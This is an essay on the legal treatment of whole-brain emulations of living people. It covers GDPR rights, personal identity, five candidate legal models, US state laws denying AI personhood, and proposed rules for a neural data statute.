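A program that copies the mind of an identifiable living woman is information about her, so under the GDPR it is her personal data and she is the data subject. The copy can't be a data subject itself, because the regulation protects "natural persons", a phrase that has only ever meant human beings. US state laws have the same effect, since they generally define a "consumer" as a natural person who lives in the state. All the rights over the copy under these laws therefore belong to the woman.

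If a company runs an emulation of a woman's brain, her right of access, read literally, entitles her to a copy of it, which she could run herself. She could also demand a record of what the company's emulation has said about her since it started running. The company may withhold a copy that would harm the rights of others, but this exception doesn't protect the emulation, because it has no legal rights.

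The right to data portability lets people take their data to a competitor. European regulators apply it to data that a person supplied or a device recorded, but not to what a company derived from that data, so a person whose brain was scanned could probably move the scan but perhaps not the finished emulation. The competitor could build its own emulation from the scan. Unless the first company deleted its version, both companies would then hold emulations with her memories.

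The person who was copied can also have inaccurate data about herself corrected. After running for a year, the copy would have a year of memories she does not share and perhaps different opinions. It would then be an inaccurate record of her, but correcting it would mean overwriting part of a mind.

If she withdrew her consent, the company would normally have to delete the copy. For a digital twin, that is the right result. But if the emulation is conscious and wants to go on living, her request would end its life, and nobody would have a duty to ask what it wanted. The GDPR also has a milder remedy, under which a company keeps data but stops using them. This would pause an emulation, and someone could later restart it. But she can demand this only in certain situations, such as while she disputes the data's accuracy.

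The copy would remember signing the consent form, but only the woman could withdraw from the agreement. A volunteer in an ordinary experiment can change her mind halfway through and leave, whereas the copy would experience what the woman had agreed to only when it could no longer refuse. If the woman died, the copy would lose even the indirect protection it had as her data.

Some emulations might not have a data subject. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine one called Emma, which a company builds by averaging brain scans from thousands of volunteers. The company erases her memory when she makes choices it dislikes. For office work, it resets her to a state where she believes she has just had a nap and a nice holiday, because she is most productive in that state. If nobody could recover any volunteer's data from Emma, she would count as anonymous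 under the EDPB's test, and the GDPR would not apply to anything the company did to her.

### Is the copy the same person?

The woman might reply that the copy is her, so by deleting it she decides only about herself. Parfit's view of branching makes this hard to maintain. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, he imagined a machine that scans a traveller on Earth and builds a replica of him on Mars. The traveller then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and he will die within days. Parfit thought the traveller should regard the replica's survival as about as good as his own.

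If that is right, the copy has nearly the same psychological connection to the woman who signed the form as the woman who went home does. Having the original body would not obviously entitle the woman at home to end the copy's life. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, contrasts two views: the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that a person is a pattern, which a machine could continue, and the view that a person is a particular body. On the second view, only the woman at home signed the form, and the copy, if it is conscious, is somebody else. One adult's consent does not normally bind another. Her authority over a conscious copy is therefore doubtful on either view.

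The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom say in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. In a later paper, they compare related copies to the stages of a single life. People are responsible for what their earlier selves did, so copies might share some rights and duties, for instance over a reputation or a patent. This could work for debts and royalties, but sharing a reputation does not give one copy the right to delete another.

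Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Whole Brain Emulation*, also worried about parallel copies. According to *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press release about his work on the ethics of emulation, he asked what it would mean to "kill" one version while others kept running. Less is lost if a version is killed a second after copying, when an almost identical mind continues, than if it is killed ten years later. A court could consider the time since copying, but any cut-off would be arbitrary.

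These questions matter much less if emulations aren't conscious. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human would be conscious. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular hardware, such as the way it converts information between electrical and chemical form. If so, a program that copied only the wiring and firing of neurons would feel nothing. In a 2013 talk covered in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg suggested assuming that an emulation has the same mental processes as whatever it emulates. This assumption is safer for the copy, but the woman might then have to live with a duplicate she no longer wants.

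### Proposals for minds that can be copied

Bostrom and Shulman think that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. They also think consent is not enough. If employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to their conditions.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, starts from the fact that nobody can consent to their own creation. An emulation could have an adult's mind but depend on its host for survival as completely as a small child depends on a parent, possibly forever. Chomanski considers licences for people who create emulations, inspections and punishment for abuse, but doubts that officials would be more trustworthy than the creators. He cites several studies that found child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing.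 He would rather let emulations earn money, buy protection from competing agencies and choose which country to belong to. A person whose identity would survive emulation could hire a protection agency before being emulated.

Competition might restrain hosts that already let emulations leave, but a host that controls everything an emulation sees could stop the emulation from learning that a protection agency exists. The host could also keep the emulation's earnings unless the law let the emulation own them. Chomanski's proposal therefore needs the kind of enforcement he distrusts, but it does suggest a better use for the right to portability. If the copy held that right instead of the woman, it could leave a bad host, though the host would have to delete its own version so that a second copy didn't stay behind.

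Theft is harder to prevent, because a thief can copy a mind and leave the original file untouched. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, warned of "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". He proposed giving emulations strict privacy protection and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant machines might also help. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind could amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. A thief could also experiment on a stolen copy to find psychological weaknesses, then exploit them in every other copy. The person who was copied would probably share most of those weaknesses.

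To catch such crimes, Bostrom and Shulman would let society monitor private computers, perhaps with a digital inspector that forgets everything except evidence of wrongdoing. That would be a lot of power to give a government before anyone has built a human emulation. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) also treat security as central, but their concern is the safety of society as a whole. They conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if people can protect their computing power from theft, and could destabilize international politics if they can't. They favour open research and open-source software if the computers can be kept secure. This need not conflict with privacy, because researchers can publish the code for running a brain without publishing anybody's scan.

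Shulman and Bostrom expect commercial pressure to make deletion routine, since a company could erase an outdated mind and immediately run a more productive one on the same hardware. The result could be enormous numbers of psychologically mature minds that each live very briefly. For today's most advanced AI systems, they recommend saving the final state, or enough information to reconstruct it, and suggest that spending about 0.1% of the budget on this might be reasonable. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg thinks the makers of emulations would have a duty to care for any that go wrong.

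Saving the copy would partly resolve the woman's conflict with it, since she could have the copy stopped without destroying it. But if she wanted nobody to hold a file of her memories, a sealed archive would still be a risk to her.

Shulman and Bostrom base their proposals on the number of copies on what people would accept if humans could duplicate themselves. Without limits, a rich candidate could win an election by creating voters. An equal basic income would also shrink as the number of recipients grew, until it was too small to keep a human alive. They suggest that creators might have to post a bond to cover the needs of new minds, obtain a permit under a quota, or share their own vote with their copies. If votes were shared, a person who made 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy.

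The voting rule is fair to other citizens and stops anyone from buying elections by making copies. It is less fair to the woman if a thief copied her, because she would lose almost all of her vote through a crime against her. A sensible version would protect the votes of people copied without consent. Bostrom and Shulman accept that illegally mass-produced copies might have less political power than similar minds. That is hard on the copies, who did nothing wrong, but giving them full votes would reward whoever made them.

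### Five legal models

Legislators could treat an emulation as data, property, bodily material, a likeness or a person. The table shows how each approach would probably apply to the woman and her copy.

| Model | Who decides about further copies | Can she have the copy deleted? | After her death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | She does, by giving or refusing consent | Usually | Most protection ends |
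| Property | The owner, probably the company | Only if she owns it | Her heirs inherit it if she owned it |
| Bodily material | She does, within legal limits on use and sale | Probably, before anyone has run it | Her instructions still apply |
| Likeness | She does, or whoever holds her licence | Probably, if she never authorized it | Her heirs may control it for a fixed term |
| Personhood | The copy does | No | The copy keeps its rights |

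An advantage of treating the copy as the scanned person's data is that binding law already exists. In Europe, that law would cover the scan, the stored file and the running program, and the person scanned could act under it without proving harm. The approach has a serious weakness, though, because it gives the copy no rights, even if the copy can suffer.

Property law would deal best with theft by outsiders, because an owner can recover stolen goods and claim damages. But it would also let the company sell the copy, and creditors could take it if the company went bankrupt. If the copy has a human mind, owning it is slavery, which Sandberg's suggestion avoids by having the emulation own its hardware. But anything that owns property is a legal person in at least a limited sense.

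The rules on bodily material are a better model for a scan that nobody has run. They require consent for particular uses, restrict sales and often still apply after death. But people can lose control of what others make from their tissue. In 1990 California's Supreme Court held that a leukaemia patient, John Moore, did not own the cells that his doctors had turned into a valuable cell line, though he could sue them for hiding their plans. Embryos may be a closer comparison. In 1992 Tennessee's Supreme Court put a divorcing couple's frozen embryos in a category between persons and property, and said that whichever partner wished to avoid becoming a parent should ordinarily prevail. By analogy, the woman should be able to have an emulation deleted before it first runs, though the analogy no longer applies once the emulation has woken up.

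If legislators extended likeness laws from faces and voices to minds, the woman could use them against anyone who copied her without permission. Tennessee's law already lets individuals sue, according to the law firm Orrick. But likeness rights exist so that people can control, and usually sell, the use of their image. The woman could license her copy to an advertiser without the copy's consent.

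Personhood is the only model that protects the copy for its own sake. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that an AI deserves moral consideration similar to a human's unless there is a relevant difference between them. This argument applies most easily to a faithful emulation of a human, which would have the original's memories, plans and fears. Being made of silicon does not seem to be a relevant difference, unless Mandelbaum is right that silicon rules out consciousness.

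The main objection to granting a copy personhood is that it could harm the person who was copied. If a thief copied a woman's mind, she could never have the copy deleted. Both of them would remember buying her house and marrying her husband. The law could leave existing property and family ties with the original, but it could not give her back the privacy of her memories.

A combination would work better than any one model. Before an emulation runs, the woman's refusal should be decisive, as it is for embryos. Once it runs, it needs someone to speak for it, even if legislators aren't ready to call it a person. Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused animal emulations, which cannot hire protection agencies, and keep part of the damages. A court-appointed guardian could do the same for a human copy, without the incentive to profit from abuse. The guardian could also ask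 for a pause while the court considered a request to delete the copy.

### State laws that deny personhood to AI

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a 2026 survey, counts bills in twelve US states that deny AI legal personhood, declare it not conscious or contain related provisions. Four have become law, in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026). Oklahoma's House passed another by 94 votes to 2, but the state finished its session with almost no new AI regulation, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

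The sponsors were thinking about chatbots and companies. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions AI candidates for public office and robots that companies had appointed as chief executives. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill says that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Religious belief and opposition to legal rights for rivers also influenced the bills. The best argument for the bans is that a company should not be able to blame its software for harm. That argument also applies to emulations, but a law could hold the company liable without declaring that an emulation has no rights.

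Whether the bans cover emulations depends on their wording, and Utah's is the least clear. AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) forbids courts and other government bodies from recognizing legal personhood in "artificial intelligence", which it does not define, or in "an inanimate object". The copy's lawyer could argue that its intelligence is human rather than artificial, because nobody designed it, and that a running program is not an object. The act defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens*, but uses that definition only to exclude other living things, so the copy would not have to prove that it belonged to the species. A court would probably still classify a mind that engineers built in a computer as artificial intelligence.

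Tennessee law almost certainly doesn't count a running copy as a person. The bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025) summarizes the enacted law as excluding artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the word "person" in the state's code. An emulation is a software program, however human it may be, so stealing the woman's copy in Tennessee might be a computer crime but would not be kidnapping. As introduced, the bill also defined a "natural person" as a living member of *Homo sapiens*, according to LegiPlex, but the summary of the enacted version mentions only "person".

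A pending Ohio bill, the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, goes further. As introduced, it covers any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computational methods. That would include an emulation, even if its makers insisted that it reproduces those functions instead of simulating them. The bill declares such systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes", bars them from owning property or marrying, and defines an owner as whoever creates, controls or operates one. The company running the woman's copy would therefore be its owner. A guardian could hardly argue that the copy was suffering, because it would be nonsentient by law.

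The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that laws denying personhood to AI close the question permanently. This is too strong, since a later legislature can repeal a statute, but a copy with no right to sue or vote would have difficulty seeking repeal. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes a tension in the laws of Idaho and Utah, which treat embryos as people but deny personhood to AI. Some people defend embryo personhood on the grounds that an embryo has the potential to become a person, but an AI might have that potential too. A running emulation would have a stronger claim to personhood than an embryo or an AI with that potential, because it would already think and remember as an adult does.

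The worst part of these proposals is the declaration about consciousness, because legislators' power to decide matters such as who may own a house does not extend to whether a mind is conscious.

### Rules a neural data statute could include now

No legislature has to decide whether emulations are people in order to regulate how companies make them. A neural data statute could require separate consent for any model built to imitate a particular person, including one built from a structural scan. A few further rules would deal with the problems that copying creates:

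- The consent form must state the purpose, the number of copies, who may run them and for how long.
- Nobody may sell or transfer the model without new consent, including in a bankruptcy.
- Whoever holds the model must log every copy, so that deletion is possible and theft is easier to detect.
- Nobody may use the model to find out how to manipulate the person.
- If the maker has claimed that a model is conscious or is the person, a court must hear from an independent guardian before anyone deletes it, and may order a pause in the meantime.

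The last rule would hold companies such as Eon Systems to their own promises. A company that markets a copy as a way for the customer to survive should not be able to treat that copy as an ordinary file. Companies could avoid the rule by making no such claims, so it would eventually need a scientific test. The statute should state that it does not decide whether any model is a person.

One objection is that it is too early for such rules. Even Bostrom and Shulman, who take digital minds very seriously, wrote in 2023 that calling for government regulation would be premature "relative to our state of knowledge". Nobody knows what an emulation will look like, so a definition written now might exclude emulations and cover a hospital's digital twin instead. Heavy rules could also slow the research. In 2014, Eckersley and Sandberg thought it safer for emulation to arrive sooner, while computers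 were slow enough to make its effects gradual. Computers have become much faster since then, so some of that advantage has already gone.

The objection is convincing for quotas, voting rules and personhood, which depend on facts nobody has. It is weaker for the consent rule, which would already apply to digital twins and chatbots that imitate people. A hospital could comply by adding a clear question to its forms. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* argues that questions about identity and moral status need answers before the technology matures. That is a lot to expect, but Bradley and Saad give a more practical reason to start early. Useful emulations are still far off, so nobody yet has an incentive to discount their interests. Once companies depend on copies for income, they will have a strong reason to oppose any rule that lets a copy refuse to work.
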